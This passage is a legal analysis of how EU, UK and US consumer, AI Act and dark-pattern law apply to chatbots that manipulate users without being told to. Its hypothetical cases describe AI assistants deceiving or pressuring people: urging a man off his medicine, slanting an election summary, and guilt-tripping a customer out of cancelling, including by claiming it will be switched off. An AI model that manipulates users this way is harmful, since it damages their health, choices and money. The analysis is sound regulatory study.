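The ban does not apply to lawful persuasion, which the European Commission describes as transparent and respectful of people's autonomy. A persuasive system may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but it explains its objectives, gives relevant and accurate information, and leaves people free to evaluate that information. Manipulation usually relies on hidden techniques and often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. Consent can also matter. For example, a language-learning app may use subliminal techniques if it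 is open about them and its users freely agree. Ordinary advertising is not manipulative in itself. A company that complies with data protection and consumer law is less likely to breach the ban.

These criteria work best when someone has planned the persuasion, such as a company that has its chatbot promote sponsored products and can disclose this. A company cannot disclose an objective that it does not know its chatbot has, and users cannot consent to it. A chatbot might also talk a man out of taking his medicine without anyone benefiting. Unsolicited persuasion will therefore often fail to meet the Commission's description of lawful persuasion, but it may not clearly meet the description of manipulation either. A lack of transparency does not by itself make the persuasion illegal, because an authority still has to establish every condition of the ban.

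### Exploiting vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) avoids some of these difficulties because it contains neither the word "purposefully" nor a list of techniques. It applies if a system exploits a vulnerability due to a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. The system must also have the objective or effect of materially distorting the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An authority does not have to show that the system appreciably impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision, since people in these groups may already find such decisions harder.

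The European Commission defines "exploits" as "objectively making use of" a vulnerability, so the exploitation need not be deliberate. One of its examples is a chatbot that adapts to its users, some of whom happen to be migrants. The chatbot picks up on the migrants' discontent and, when they ask it questions, pushes them towards extremist views and violence. Nothing in the example suggests that the provider wanted this.

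The Commission is more lenient about a system that inadvertently disadvantages poor people because of biased training data, and does not automatically treat this as exploitation. It may be exploitation, however, if the company knows that the system unlawfully discriminates and is likely to cause significant harm, and has not corrected the problem. A company's knowledge can therefore matter even where the Act does not mention purpose.

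The ban also covers only the groups it names, which include children, older people, people with disabilities, people in extreme poverty and members of ethnic or religious minorities. It does not cover lonely people, because the Commission regards loneliness as something anyone may experience and not as a social or economic situation. An authority could still take loneliness into account under Article 5(1)(a), but it would again have to meet the "purposefully" requirement.

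### Fines and enforcers

Companies have had to comply with both bans since February 2025, but the enforcement rules have applied only since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Sorainen (2026), the Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the bans together on that date. The national authorities are market surveillance authorities, which work within the EU's system of product regulation. PPC Land's *EU clarifies boundary between influence and manipulation under AI Act* reports that the main one in Denmark, for example, is the Agency for Digital Government. National authorities can start a case themselves or respond to a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a violation. When a case crosses borders, the authority must inform the Commission and the other member states, and the Commission can then decide whether the system is a prohibited practice.

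A company that breaches either ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller businesses, the maximum is the lower of the two. According to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026), authorities can also order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system, generally within 15 working days. An order to correct a chatbot that has learned to manipulate people may be more useful than a fine.

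No published decision on manipulation under Article 5 seems to exist yet. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (May 2026) noted a lack of practical experience with the bans, and any investigation that began after August would still be at an early stage. But the Commission said that the most harmful self-help chatbots could fall under the bans on manipulation, as could companion chatbots that manipulate users or exploit their vulnerabilities, and it promised to monitor both kinds closely.

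The same report shows that the Commission concluded that the ban in Article 5(1)(a) did not cover AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, because these systems do not manipulate the victims into doing anything. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that amendments to the Act have since banned such systems separately, with effect from 2 December 2026.

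### The three cases under the ban

The medication case has the best chance of success. The man's hospital stay is a significant physical harm, and he stopped taking his medicine after the assistant urged him to for weeks. If the assistant made false claims about the drug, an authority could argue that it used a deceptive technique. If it relied on flattery or the man's trust, the authority would have to argue that the technique was purposefully manipulative, which is easier under the Commission's reading than under the critics'. Bad advice without falsehood or psychological pressure might not count as deceptive or manipulative.

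The provider could reply that the man already had doubts about his medicine, or that the advice was an incidental error. The second argument would be weaker if the provider knew that people often asked the assistant about their health but never tested how it responded over several weeks. The case resembles the Commission's example of the well-being chatbot, except that this assistant was not built to give health advice. Article 5(1)(b) would apply only if the assistant exploited a vulnerability due to the man's age, a disability or his social or economic situation, and having a prescription is not enough to show one.

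The election case is doubtful from the start, because the assistant may have misled the woman only by leaving things out. An authority could try to classify the one-sided summary as misdirection, which means drawing attention to some content so that people do not notice other content. The European Commission lists misdirection as a possible subliminal technique, and the word "purposefully" in the ban does not apply to subliminal techniques. But every summary leaves something out, and calling this one "subliminal" would stretch the word a long way.

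Even if the authority succeeded, it would struggle to show significant harm. The Commission accepts that broader harm to society can add to physical, psychological or financial harm in certain cases, but it does not say whether a changed vote would be enough on its own. The Future of Privacy Forum similarly says that political profiling could significantly affect citizens without causing them significant harm. The result might be different if the assistant had pushed her towards violence, as in the example of the chatbot that radicalises migrants.

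The ban probably does not cover the subscription case because the harm is too small. The chatbot's pleading may well have distorted the customer's decision, but she loses only €180 over a year. If the same chatbot kept 100,000 customers from leaving, they would together lose €18 million over a year. The number of people affected is relevant to whether harm is significant, but the Commission also requires a significant effect on each individual, so it is not clear that many small losses would qualify.

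The customer would have a stronger case if the conversations had made her emotionally dependent on the chatbot and damaged her mental health, but one plea during a cancellation is unlikely to do that. European consumer law does not require significant harm, so it is a more promising basis for her complaint.

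## European and British law on unfair commercial practices

The European Union's main law on unfair commercial practices is the *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), which member states have written into their national laws. It protects consumers' economic interests against unfair treatment by businesses before, during and after a sale. Under European consumer law, even a loss of 15 euros a month can be enough for a case.

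An authority or court applies the directive as a sequence of tests:

1. Is there a commercial practice by a trader? A trader is anyone acting for business purposes, or acting on behalf of someone who is. A commercial practice is any act, omission or communication by a trader that is directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers. Services count as products.
2. Is the practice on the blacklist? Annex I lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so an authority does not have to show how they affect consumers.
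3. Is it misleading? Article 6 covers false information and presentation that is likely to deceive, and Article 7 covers the omission of important information.
4. Is it aggressive? Articles 8 and 9 cover harassment, coercion and undue influence that significantly impair a consumer's freedom of choice.
5. If it is none of these, does it still breach professional diligence and materially distort consumers' economic behaviour? Article 5 prohibits practices that do both.

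A commercial practice is unfair if the answer to any one of the other questions is yes. Except for the blacklist question, a yes requires that the practice leads, or is likely to lead, the average consumer to take a transactional decision that he or she would not otherwise have taken.

A transactional decision is a decision about whether or how to buy a product, pay for it, keep it, get rid of it or exercise a contractual right over it. Deciding to do nothing also counts. In *Trento Sviluppo v AGCM* (2013), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) read the term to include any decision directly related to whether to buy, such as the decision to enter a shop. A customer who contacts a support chatbot to cancel and then stays has taken a transactional decision. But Hinrichs and De Hert (2025) point out in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, a commentary on a later judgment, that under *Trento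 Sviluppo* false information is unlawful only if it is also likely to change a transactional decision.

### Honest mistakes

The CJEU's clearest ruling on intent concerns a customer cancelling a television subscription. In 2010, a Hungarian subscriber named Szabó asked the cable company UPC which period his latest invoice covered. UPC told him it ran until 10 February 2011, but it ended on 10 January. Szabó therefore cancelled from the February date, and UPC later billed him 5,243 forints for the extra weeks. He complained that he had paid two providers for the same period, and the consumer authority fined UPC 25,000 forints.

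A Budapest court set the fine aside. In its view, UPC had made a simple clerical error, typing a 2 instead of a 1. The error affected one customer, who could have found the right date elsewhere, and UPC had not meant to mislead him.

The CJEU rejected this reasoning in *UPC Magyarorszag* (2015). It held that one false statement to one consumer can be a misleading commercial practice, and that it is "entirely irrelevant" whether the trader acted unintentionally. The small extra cost and Szabó's ability to check the date himself were also irrelevant. The information only had to be objectively wrong and capable of influencing his decision. The authority did not have to show separately that UPC had breached professional diligence. Intent matters only in setting the penalty, when a national authority or court can consider it along with how often the practice occurred and how much harm it did.

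A streaming firm whose chatbot invented a cancellation date would be in much the same position as UPC. The firm might argue under the AI Act that the false date was an incidental hallucination and that it had taken proper precautions. Under the directive, those precautions might reduce the fine, but they would not make the statement lawful.

*UPC* is less clearly relevant to a chatbot that pleads, because the case concerned a false date, not emotional pressure. The CJEU relied partly on Article 11, which lets authorities act against any unfair practice, including an aggressive one, without proving intention, negligence or actual loss. But an authority must first show that the practice is aggressive, and some of the wording in the definition of undue influence seems to describe deliberate conduct.

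A chatbot can also mislead a customer without stating anything false. In *Canal Digital* (2016), the CJEU considered a Danish company's advertisements for television subscriptions, which displayed a monthly charge prominently and a second charge much less visibly. Hinrichs and De Hert conclude from the case that a trader can mislead customers by disproportionately emphasising some of the information, even if it has provided all of it. A chatbot might mislead a customer in this way if it listed everything she would lose by cancelling and mentioned only in passing that she could rejoin at any time on the same terms.

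### A chatbot's reply as the trader's conduct

A chatbot is not a legal person, so it cannot itself be a trader. But the streaming firm chose to handle customer service through the chatbot, and the CJEU held in *UPC* that information given to a subscriber as part of after-sales service is a commercial practice. The firm might object that nobody on its staff wrote, approved or even saw the plea. However, the judgment in *UPC* does not identify who typed the wrong digit, and its reasoning does not depend on a human having done so. A company can hardly disown a wrong bill because its software generated it, and there seems to be no reason to treat a chatbot's reply differently.

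The CJEU does not seem to have decided a case about a chatbot yet. A firm would have a better argument if, for example, a customer had spent an hour tricking the chatbot into begging, because the result would be weak evidence of how the firm treats its customers.

The British regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), says in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that a business is responsible for what an AI agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or provides the agent. The business therefore remains responsible to its customers when the supplier is at fault, though it may have a claim against the supplier.

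### The average consumer

To judge how a practice is likely to affect people, the directive uses an imaginary average consumer who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. An Italian court asked the CJEU whether this consumer is perfectly rational. The case concerned Compass Banca, which offered personal loans together with unrelated insurance and had customers sign both contracts at once. Italy's competition authority found that many customers believed they needed the optional insurance to get the loan, and fined the bank 4.7 million euros for an aggressive practice.

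In *Compass Banca SpA contre Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato* (2024), the CJEU accepted that cognitive biases can impair the average consumer's decisions. However, the mere risk of such a bias is not enough, and an authority must establish that the practice would materially distort the behaviour of a reasonably observant person in the specific circumstances. The Court also held that offering a loan and insurance together was not aggressive in itself, because it involved no act of pressure, although it could still be misleading.

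Hinrichs and De Hert consider this a rather high threshold and expect national courts to apply it differently. A regulator challenging a chatbot's plea would have to explain why that plea, at that point in a cancellation, would probably make a sensible customer stay. Citing psychological research on guilt would not be enough on its own.

A regulator would not necessarily need an experiment to do this, because the average consumer is not a statistical concept and national courts can use their own judgement. *Who is the average consumer?* (2024), a legal commentary on the case, argues that judges who do so are really deciding how much protection consumers ought to have. Judges might disagree, for example, about whether a sensible adult would ignore a begging computer program or be swayed by guilt.

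Experiments could still influence that decision, but the available evidence is mixed. In De Freitas and colleagues' study of companion apps, begging by the app kept people chatting longer but also made them more inclined to give it up. Neither result shows whether a plea from a streaming service would keep anyone paying.

The lonely customer in the subscription case is more susceptible than most people, which weakens her claim. The average consumer is an objective standard that does not vary with a particular customer's knowledge or care. The directive gives extra protection to clearly identifiable groups who are particularly vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, if the trader could reasonably have foreseen the effect on them. Loneliness is not on that list. She could argue that the chatbot wrote its plea for her alone, so the relevant consumer is a typical person in her situation.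 This argument resembles the Commission's approach to personalised messages under the AI Act, but it fits less easily with a standard meant to be the same for everyone.

### Pleading as undue influence

The directive defines undue influence as "exploiting a position of power" over the consumer to apply pressure, in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. The trader does not have to use or threaten force. Private law has a doctrine with the same name but different requirements.

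The closest precedent for a chatbot's plea is a case about Orange Polska, a Polish telecoms company whose customers had to sign their contracts while the courier who had delivered them waited. The CJEU held that this was not aggressive in itself, even if the customer had no time to study the documents (*ECJ in Orange Polska*, 2019). It would be aggressive only if further conduct made the customer uncomfortable or confused their thinking. The Court's examples included a courier who warns that a delay will mean worse terms, and one who says his employer could give him a bad assessment if the customer refuses to sign.

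The courier facing a bad assessment makes the customer feel responsible for what will happen to him, without threatening the customer. A chatbot's guilt trip works the same way. This kind of plea could qualify as an aggressive practice even under the judgment's view of such practices, which the commentary criticises as restrictive.

Point 30 of the blacklist prohibits a trader from explicitly telling consumers that his job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if they do not buy. A chatbot might make a similar plea by writing that the firm will switch it off if the customer leaves. But the chatbot has no job and is not the trader, and the customer is cancelling a product rather than refusing to buy one. Because the CJEU treats the blacklist as exhaustive, an authority probably could not apply point 30 to this message. It could still cite the similarity when arguing that the message was aggressive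 under Articles 8 and 9.

The streaming firm's "position of power" is harder to identify. It arguably comes from the firm's control of the cancellation process. If the customer can cancel only through the chatbot, she has to get past the plea to exercise her right to leave. Article 9 tells authorities to consider, among other factors, whether the trader has put up disproportionate obstacles to ending a contract. If a cancel button is visible on the same page, the firm has little power over her. A trader's general advantage over consumers is a weaker basis for the argument. In *UPC*, the CJEU described consumers in general as weaker and less well informed than traders, so if that were enough, every trader would hold a position of power and the phrase would add nothing.

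There are good reasons to doubt that the firm must have meant to apply pressure, although the word "exploiting" might suggest it. The French version of the directive, which has equal authority, uses the more neutral *utilisation* ("use"). In *Compass Banca*, the CJEU also described undue influence in terms of unfair conduct that has the effect of putting pressure on the consumer. Article 9 refers explicitly to the trader's state of mind when it lists, as another factor, the exploitation of a serious misfortune of which the trader is aware, in order to influence the consumer's decision. That wording would be unnecessary if undue influence always required knowledge and purpose.

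That factor could matter if the customer had told the chatbot about a recent bereavement and the chatbot had used it in its plea. The firm would have the transcript on its servers, but perhaps nobody had read it, so it is an open question whether the firm was "aware" of her loss. The authority could win without answering that question, because the factors in Article 9 are matters to consider, not conditions it must prove.

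An unplanned plea can therefore be aggressive, but not every plea is. Article 9 also makes timing and persistence relevant. A chatbot that writes "we'd be sorry to see you go" and then cancels the subscription has hardly limited the user's freedom, but it probably has if it ignores three requests to cancel and answers each with a more desperate message.

### Professional diligence

If a plea is neither misleading nor forceful enough to be aggressive, an authority can still rely on Article 5, which requires both a breach of professional diligence and a material distortion of consumers' behaviour. Professional diligence is the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect from a trader, in line with honest market practice and good faith.

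This test depends on how careful the firm was, not on what it intended. A firm could argue that it met the standard if it checked how its chatbot responds to cancellations, read a sample of transcripts and fixed the problems it found. That argument could protect the firm if its chatbot mildly guilt-trips a customer who tries to cancel, but not if the chatbot gives a false date, because an authority does not have to prove a lack of care in cases of misleading practices.

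### The British Act and its regulator

In the United Kingdom, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has governed unfair commercial practices since April 2025. It replaced regulations that had implemented the directive, and it keeps the same main categories: misleading practices, aggressive practices, breaches of professional diligence and blacklisted practices. British courts may consider CJEU judgments made after Brexit, such as *Compass Banca*, but do not have to follow them.

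The largest change is in enforcement. The CMA previously had to take a business to court, but now it can decide that the business has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of worldwide turnover. It can also require the business to compensate customers. The law firm HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026) notes that these powers apply to the conduct of AI agents in the same way as to human conduct.

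The CMA expects businesses to train and test their AI agents, monitor them regularly with human oversight, and act quickly when something goes wrong. A customer service agent must give accurate information about prices, products and customers' rights, and must not make those rights difficult to exercise. Businesses should tell customers that they are dealing with AI if this might affect their decisions. The customer in the subscription case might feel less guilty about leaving if she knew that no human employee was pleading with her, so failing to tell her could be a misleading omission.

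The guidance is not entirely clear about whether a business that has done all of this is still liable if its agent breaks the law. It warns that a business may break the law if it fails to train its agent or to fix problems quickly, which sounds like a duty of care. But it also states that the business is ultimately responsible if the agent does something illegal, which sounds like strict liability. Both can be true, because care matters for the professional diligence test but is no general excuse for misleading or aggressive practices. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), another law firm's note, adds that the guidance is not legally binding.

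The guidance's worked examples concern incorrect information, refunds and unlabelled endorsements, not emotional pressure. The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a research paper published the same day, addresses pressure more directly. It states that steering, pressuring or misleading consumers in ways that harm their economic interests is likely to be unlawful when an AI agent does it. It identifies a higher risk of manipulative design where agents optimise for engagement or sales, and it puts more weight on how the technology affects consumers' decisions than on how new it is. This suggests fairly strongly that the CMA would not accept the defence that nobody told the agent to act this way.

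### The three cases under consumer law

The subscription case fits this law better than the AI Act. The streaming firm is a trader, its customer service is a commercial practice, and the decision to keep paying is a transactional decision. The amount of money doesn't matter, nor does it matter that the firm wanted the chatbot only to answer questions.

An authority would still have to show that the plea was unfair. If the chatbot wrote that it would miss the customer, that was arguably false, but Article 6 covers deception about particular matters, such as the product, its price and the consumer's rights, and these do not obviously include a chatbot's feelings. Article 7 prohibits a trader from hiding the commercial intent behind a practice, but here the firm had none to hide. The better claim is that the plea was aggressive. That claim would be strong if the chatbot kept pleading or obstructed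 cancellation, and weak if it pleaded once and the customer could easily have cancelled anyway.

In the medication case, the assistant's provider is a trader supplying the man with a service, but his decision was about his health. One could call it a transactional decision, because someone who stops taking a drug also stops buying it. This is somewhat artificial, especially since the provider does not sell the drug, and the directive protects economic interests rather than health. The directive would apply to the provider more easily if the assistant had claimed to be as reliable as a doctor and the man had kept his subscription for that reason, because the claim would be a false statement about the provider's own product. Even then, the case would be about why he paid for the assistant, although the serious harm was that he ended up in hospital.

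The law on unfair commercial practices does not cover the election case because a vote is not a transactional decision, even on the broad reading in *Trento Sviluppo*. The woman did not buy, keep or cancel anything because of the assistant's arguments, so it makes no difference how one-sided or insistent they were. If the provider had advertised the assistant as politically neutral and she had paid for it because of that, she might have a complaint about the advertisement, but the law would still not protect her decision about whom to vote for.

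## Rules against dark patterns

The British designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010 for tricks in web design, such as pre-ticked boxes and hard-to-find cancellation links. Legislators in Europe and the United States have since written rules against them. Most of these rules concern interfaces, and their drafters mainly had buttons, menus and pop-ups in mind. An inspector can take a screenshot of a page with a hidden cancel button, but a chatbot's plea not to cancel may exist in only one conversation. The model composes it afresh, so the next customer may get different words or no plea at all.

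Researchers already apply the term "dark patterns" to conversation. Shi and colleagues define dark patterns in language models as manipulative or deceptive behaviour in dialogue, and DarkBench counts them in models' replies. But a court has to interpret the words of a statute, which usually refer to an interface and to a company that designed or runs it. Participants in Shi and colleagues' study often took flattery for ordinary chatbot behaviour, and they disagreed about who was responsible for the manipulative replies. Some blamed companies and developers, while others blamed the model or its users.

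### The Digital Services Act

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online intermediaries, prohibits online platform providers from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users. It also prohibits interfaces that otherwise materially distort or impair users' ability to make free and informed decisions.

This wording could well cover a chatbot. The DSA defines an online interface as any software, including websites and apps, so a chat window and the program behind it plausibly count. A recital (one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act) describes dark patterns as practices that distort people's choices "either on purpose or in effect", so a regulator should not have to show that anyone meant to manipulate users.

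Article 25 seems to cover what an interface communicates as well as its layout. In December 2025, the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million for several breaches of the DSA, including one over the blue checkmark beside users' names. Anyone could buy the checkmark without X meaningfully verifying who they were, so it misled people about which accounts were genuine. The subscription case differs because no company chose the plea, whereas X chose the checkmark and showed it to everyone in the same form.

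The larger obstacle is that the article covers only online platforms, which store information for their users and make it available to the public, as social networks and marketplaces do. A streaming firm that shows its own catalogue is not a platform in this sense, and neither is an assistant that answers one person in private. Grok, the chatbot built into X, comes closer because it is part of a platform and posts some of its replies publicly.

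Article 25(2) also excludes practices that fall under EU law on unfair commercial practices or data protection. If courts read this exclusion broadly, Article 25 will rarely apply to commercial persuasion, even on a platform. It could matter more outside commerce, for example if a social network's built-in assistant pushed users towards one political party. A vote is not a transactional decision, so the exclusion for commercial practices would probably not apply, and Article 25 is not limited to decisions about purchases.

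### California's privacy rules

Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, an interface counts as a dark pattern if it is "designed or manipulated" in a way that has the effect of substantially weakening people's ability to make their own choices. Agreement obtained through a dark pattern does not count as consent.

Despite the word "designed", regulations that took effect in 2023 do not require that anyone intended this effect. The business's intent is a factor to consider, but it is not decisive. An interface may be a dark pattern if the business did not intend the effect but knows about it and does not remedy it. Deliberate ignorance of the effect also counts against the business.

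This approach suits AI systems because it takes account of what a company does after a problem appears. A company whose chatbot unexpectedly starts pleading with people would have a good defence if it promptly fixed the problem, but a poor one if it had avoided reading the transcripts. The regulations also require businesses to avoid confusing language and interactive elements, so they clearly cover words.

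However, these rules protect only choices about personal information, such as whether a business may sell it. If a customer asked a chatbot to stop the sale of her viewing history and the chatbot pleaded with her until she gave up, a regulator could argue that the plea was a dark pattern. The rules would not cover the same plea if she had asked to cancel her subscription.

### Online subscriptions and Amazon Prime

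The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA) is the main US federal statute on online subscriptions. It applies when a company keeps charging customers until they tell it to stop. The company must clearly disclose all material terms before it collects payment details, get the customer's express informed consent before charging, and provide "simple mechanisms" for stopping the charges.

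ROSCA does not mention dark patterns, which makes it easier to apply to a chatbot. A court can ask whether the customer had a simple way to stop the charges, without deciding whether a sentence is part of an interface or whether anyone designed it. A chatbot that answers every request to cancel with another plea makes stopping the charges less simple. A company can break ROSCA without meaning to, but to obtain civil penalties, the government must show that the company knew its conduct was unlawful or that the circumstances imply it knew.

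The best-known ROSCA case concerns Amazon Prime, the retailer's paid membership. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, sued Amazon in 2023, alleging that it had enrolled people without their consent and made it needlessly hard to cancel. According to the FTC, cancelling took four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, and Amazon's staff called the process "Iliad", after Homer's long epic poem.

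In September 2025, a federal judge ruled that Amazon had violated ROSCA by collecting payment details before disclosing Prime's terms. Days into the trial on the remaining claims, Amazon settled for $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, to give customers a clear button for declining Prime, and to make cancelling easy.

The case settled before the court ruled on whether the cancellation process was simple enough. Amazon had planned that process, and the FTC alleged that Amazon's leaders had slowed or rejected simpler designs because these would reduce revenue. If a streaming firm's chatbot began pleading with customers to stay without being instructed to, the firm might have no record of similar discussions. The FTC could still argue that cancelling was not simple, but it would have more trouble obtaining penalties.

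The FTC has also tried to directly regulate cancellation by chatbot. A rule it adopted in 2024 would have barred companies from making customers deal with a live or virtual representative, such as a chatbot, to cancel online unless they had dealt with one to sign up. A federal appeals court struck down the whole rule on procedural grounds in July 2025, before companies had to comply with this part of it.

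### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would close much of the gap that the DSA leaves. The Commission published the proposal on 11 November 2026 as COM(2026) 1100. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, still have to agree on a text. The rules would apply only 12 months after the act enters into force, so they are unlikely to apply before 2028.

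The proposal would replace the directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. The regulation would keep the directive's substance, including the bans on misleading and aggressive practices and the existing blacklist. A new chapter would add rules for digital markets, and any breach of that chapter would automatically be an unfair commercial practice.

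EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10(1) borrows from Article 25 of the DSA. It would forbid traders to design, organise or operate an online interface in a way that "is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. Unlike Article 25, it would apply to every trader with an online interface, not just to platforms, so it would cover the streaming firm. The words "is likely to" make this an effect test, so a regulator would not have to prove intent or show that a particular customer changed her mind.

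Article 10(2) refers to a new part of the blacklist on deceptive design. *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* (Dolejš), a Czech trade-press article, counts 62 blacklisted practices in the proposal, ten of them dark patterns. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) argues that existing law often prohibits such designs already, but that regulators have had to prove unfairness through complex legal assessments. A blacklist makes such assessments unnecessary. A chatbot could use several of the ten practices through words alone.

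| Blacklisted practice | How a chatbot might do it |
|---|---|
| Repeatedly trying to make people reverse a decision | It answers each request to cancel with a new plea |
| Presenting a refusal as the wrong choice | It tells a customer that she will regret turning down an offer |
| Making it complicated to refuse | It keeps asking for further reasons before it accepts a "no" |
| Suggesting that the highlighted option is the only one | It offers to pause the subscription and implies that cancelling is impossible |

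At present, only the EU's legislature can change the blacklist. Article 10(3) would let the Commission add chatbot tricks that the list does not cover by delegated act, which is faster than passing a new law. But the EU's treaties reserve the essential elements of a law to the legislature, and the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a dispute over whether a new outright ban counts as an essential element.

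For widespread infringements with an EU dimension, the Commission could investigate companies itself and fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. National authorities would handle other cases. In coordinated cross-border cases, the maximum national fine would have to be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. For a firm with a worldwide turnover of €2 billion, €200 million of it in those countries, the Commission's maximum would be €120 million, and the national maximum could be as low as €8 million.

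Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the power to update the blacklist but think it is too narrow because it covers only digital practices. They would let the Commission update the whole list. The current limit could also matter for chatbots. For example, the Commission could not extend the existing entry on claims that a trader's job is at risk to cover a chatbot that says the firm will switch it off, and would have to create a new entry in the digital part.

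Sibony and colleagues also object to the act's title, since the act would govern unfair practices offline as well as online. They suggest "Unfair Commercial Practices Regulation" instead. They leave open whether the proposal protects consumers well enough when AI agents are involved. Meineck (2026), who criticises the proposal's weak points in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, calls the general ban on dark patterns ambitious but says that much will depend on whether authorities can enforce it.

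### Chatbots and AI agents in the proposal

The proposal's most detailed rules on AI concern agents that buy things for people. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an article by the law firm William Fry, explains that Article 26 would apply to traders that offer consumers such agents. On first use, consumers would choose whether to confirm every contract, none, or only certain ones, such as those above a set price. If the agent's provider received payment for proposing a contract, or had a conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation, whatever the consumer had chosen.

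That rule works well when someone has paid for an agent to persuade people. It does less about unsolicited persuasion, because if an agent favours a brand only because of a slant in its training data, no one has paid for that. The customer could choose to confirm every purchase but might still not recognise the bias behind a recommendation.

Article 17 is more relevant to chatbots that try to keep people talking. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, it recognises that certain AI interactions, like autoplay and endless scrolling, can encourage compulsive or excessive use. Its main remedy is an off switch. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn such features off by default, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt their business models. An off switch is also a poor remedy for unsolicited persuasion, because the company may not know that its AI system is persuading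 people.

The proposal would also make clear that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision, as Sibony and colleagues point out. This would help authorities in cases about companion apps whose chatbots make people feel guilty for saying goodbye, like the apps De Freitas and colleagues tested, because the authorities would not have to connect the guilt to a payment.

### Output that nobody designed

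Nobody designed the plea in the subscription case, so whether Article 10(1) covers it depends largely on the verbs "designing, organising or operating". The same verbs appear in Article 25 of the DSA, and no court seems to have decided yet whether they cover a sentence that a model composed by itself.

One argument for applying the rule to a chatbot's replies is that "operating" must cover something that "designing" does not. A firm that puts a chatbot on its website and keeps it running operates it, even if nobody at the firm chose its words. Customers also experience the replies as part of the interface. If a cancellation page had a button labelled "No, I don't care about losing my friends here", few lawyers would doubt that the label was part of the interface. A firm should not be able to avoid the rule by having a model write a similar message in a chat window.

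The proposal offers some support for this argument. Sibony and colleagues list Article 29 among the proposal's outright bans. It would prohibit any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the chapter on digital fairness. This could stop a firm from deliberately replacing a lawful cancellation page with a chatbot that pleads with customers to stay. It would be less useful against a firm that installed the chatbot for ordinary reasons and did not expect what it wrote.

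On the other side, Article 10(1) concerns the "manner" in which a trader designs, organises or operates an interface, which suggests a practice more lasting than a single reply. A firm could also argue that it cannot read every sentence before its chatbot sends it, and that a law with such large fines should define the offence precisely.

The Commission also used different wording in the KIDS Act, a proposal on children's safety online that it published in September 2026. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) reports that the proposal would require providers of AI companions open to minors to avoid features and "system behaviors" that simulate relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependence. The obligation would also apply to general conversational chatbots. A firm could argue that the Commission refers to a system's behaviour when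 it wants to regulate it, and that it chose to regulate interfaces in Article 10.

This comparison is not decisive, because the two proposals have different purposes and a broad word such as "interface" can include behaviour without naming it. Article 17 causes a related difficulty, because a company might claim that engaging AI features need only an off switch to comply with the law. Domínguez de Olazábal wants the legislature to clarify whether such features could still be unlawful under the general bans.

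The rule is probably best read to mean that a firm operates its interface manipulatively if the interface regularly manipulates people, whether a person or an AI system wrote the words. If the chatbot often pleads with customers not to cancel, the pleading is part of how the firm's cancellation process works. A single unusual reply does not fit the word "manner" well. A firm that knew about the pleading and left the chatbot running would also find it hard to deny that it was operating the interface manipulatively, much as it would under California's regulations.

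Even if a court preferred the narrow reading, the plea could still break the bans on misleading and aggressive practices, which do not require an interface. The streaming firm would then lose its strongest argument, that nobody designed the message.

### The three cases under dark-pattern rules

In the subscription case, neither Article 25 of the DSA nor California's definition applies, because the streaming firm is not an online platform and the customer's decision is not about her personal information. Whether the other rules apply depends on how the chatbot pleads with her to stay and whether she has another way to cancel.

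Suppose a customer can cancel a subscription only through a firm's chatbot, and it answers each of her three requests with a plea to stay until she gives in. Under ROSCA, the FTC would have a good argument that the firm did not provide a simple way to stop the charges, whatever its instructions to the chatbot. If the Digital Fairness Act became law in its present form, an EU authority could also rely on the blacklist entry about repeated attempts to reverse a decision. The firm could not defend itself by arguing that a sensible customer would have ignored the pleas.

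If the chatbot pleads only once and the same page has a working cancel button, the case is much weaker. ROSCA requires a simple way to cancel, and she has one. Under the Digital Fairness Act, one plea is hardly a repeated attempt, so the authority would have to show under Article 10(1) that the firm operated its interface in a way likely to manipulate consumers. Transcripts of other cancellations would matter more than hers alone. Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act* reports that a leaked draft also required a clear button for cancelling subscriptions. If that requirement became law, fewer customers would have to negotiate with a chatbot to cancel.

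The proposal might give her loneliness more legal weight than it has now. It expands the directive's short list of vulnerabilities to include any misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair a consumer's judgment. Severe loneliness could meet that description, although the firm could argue that ordinary loneliness does not.

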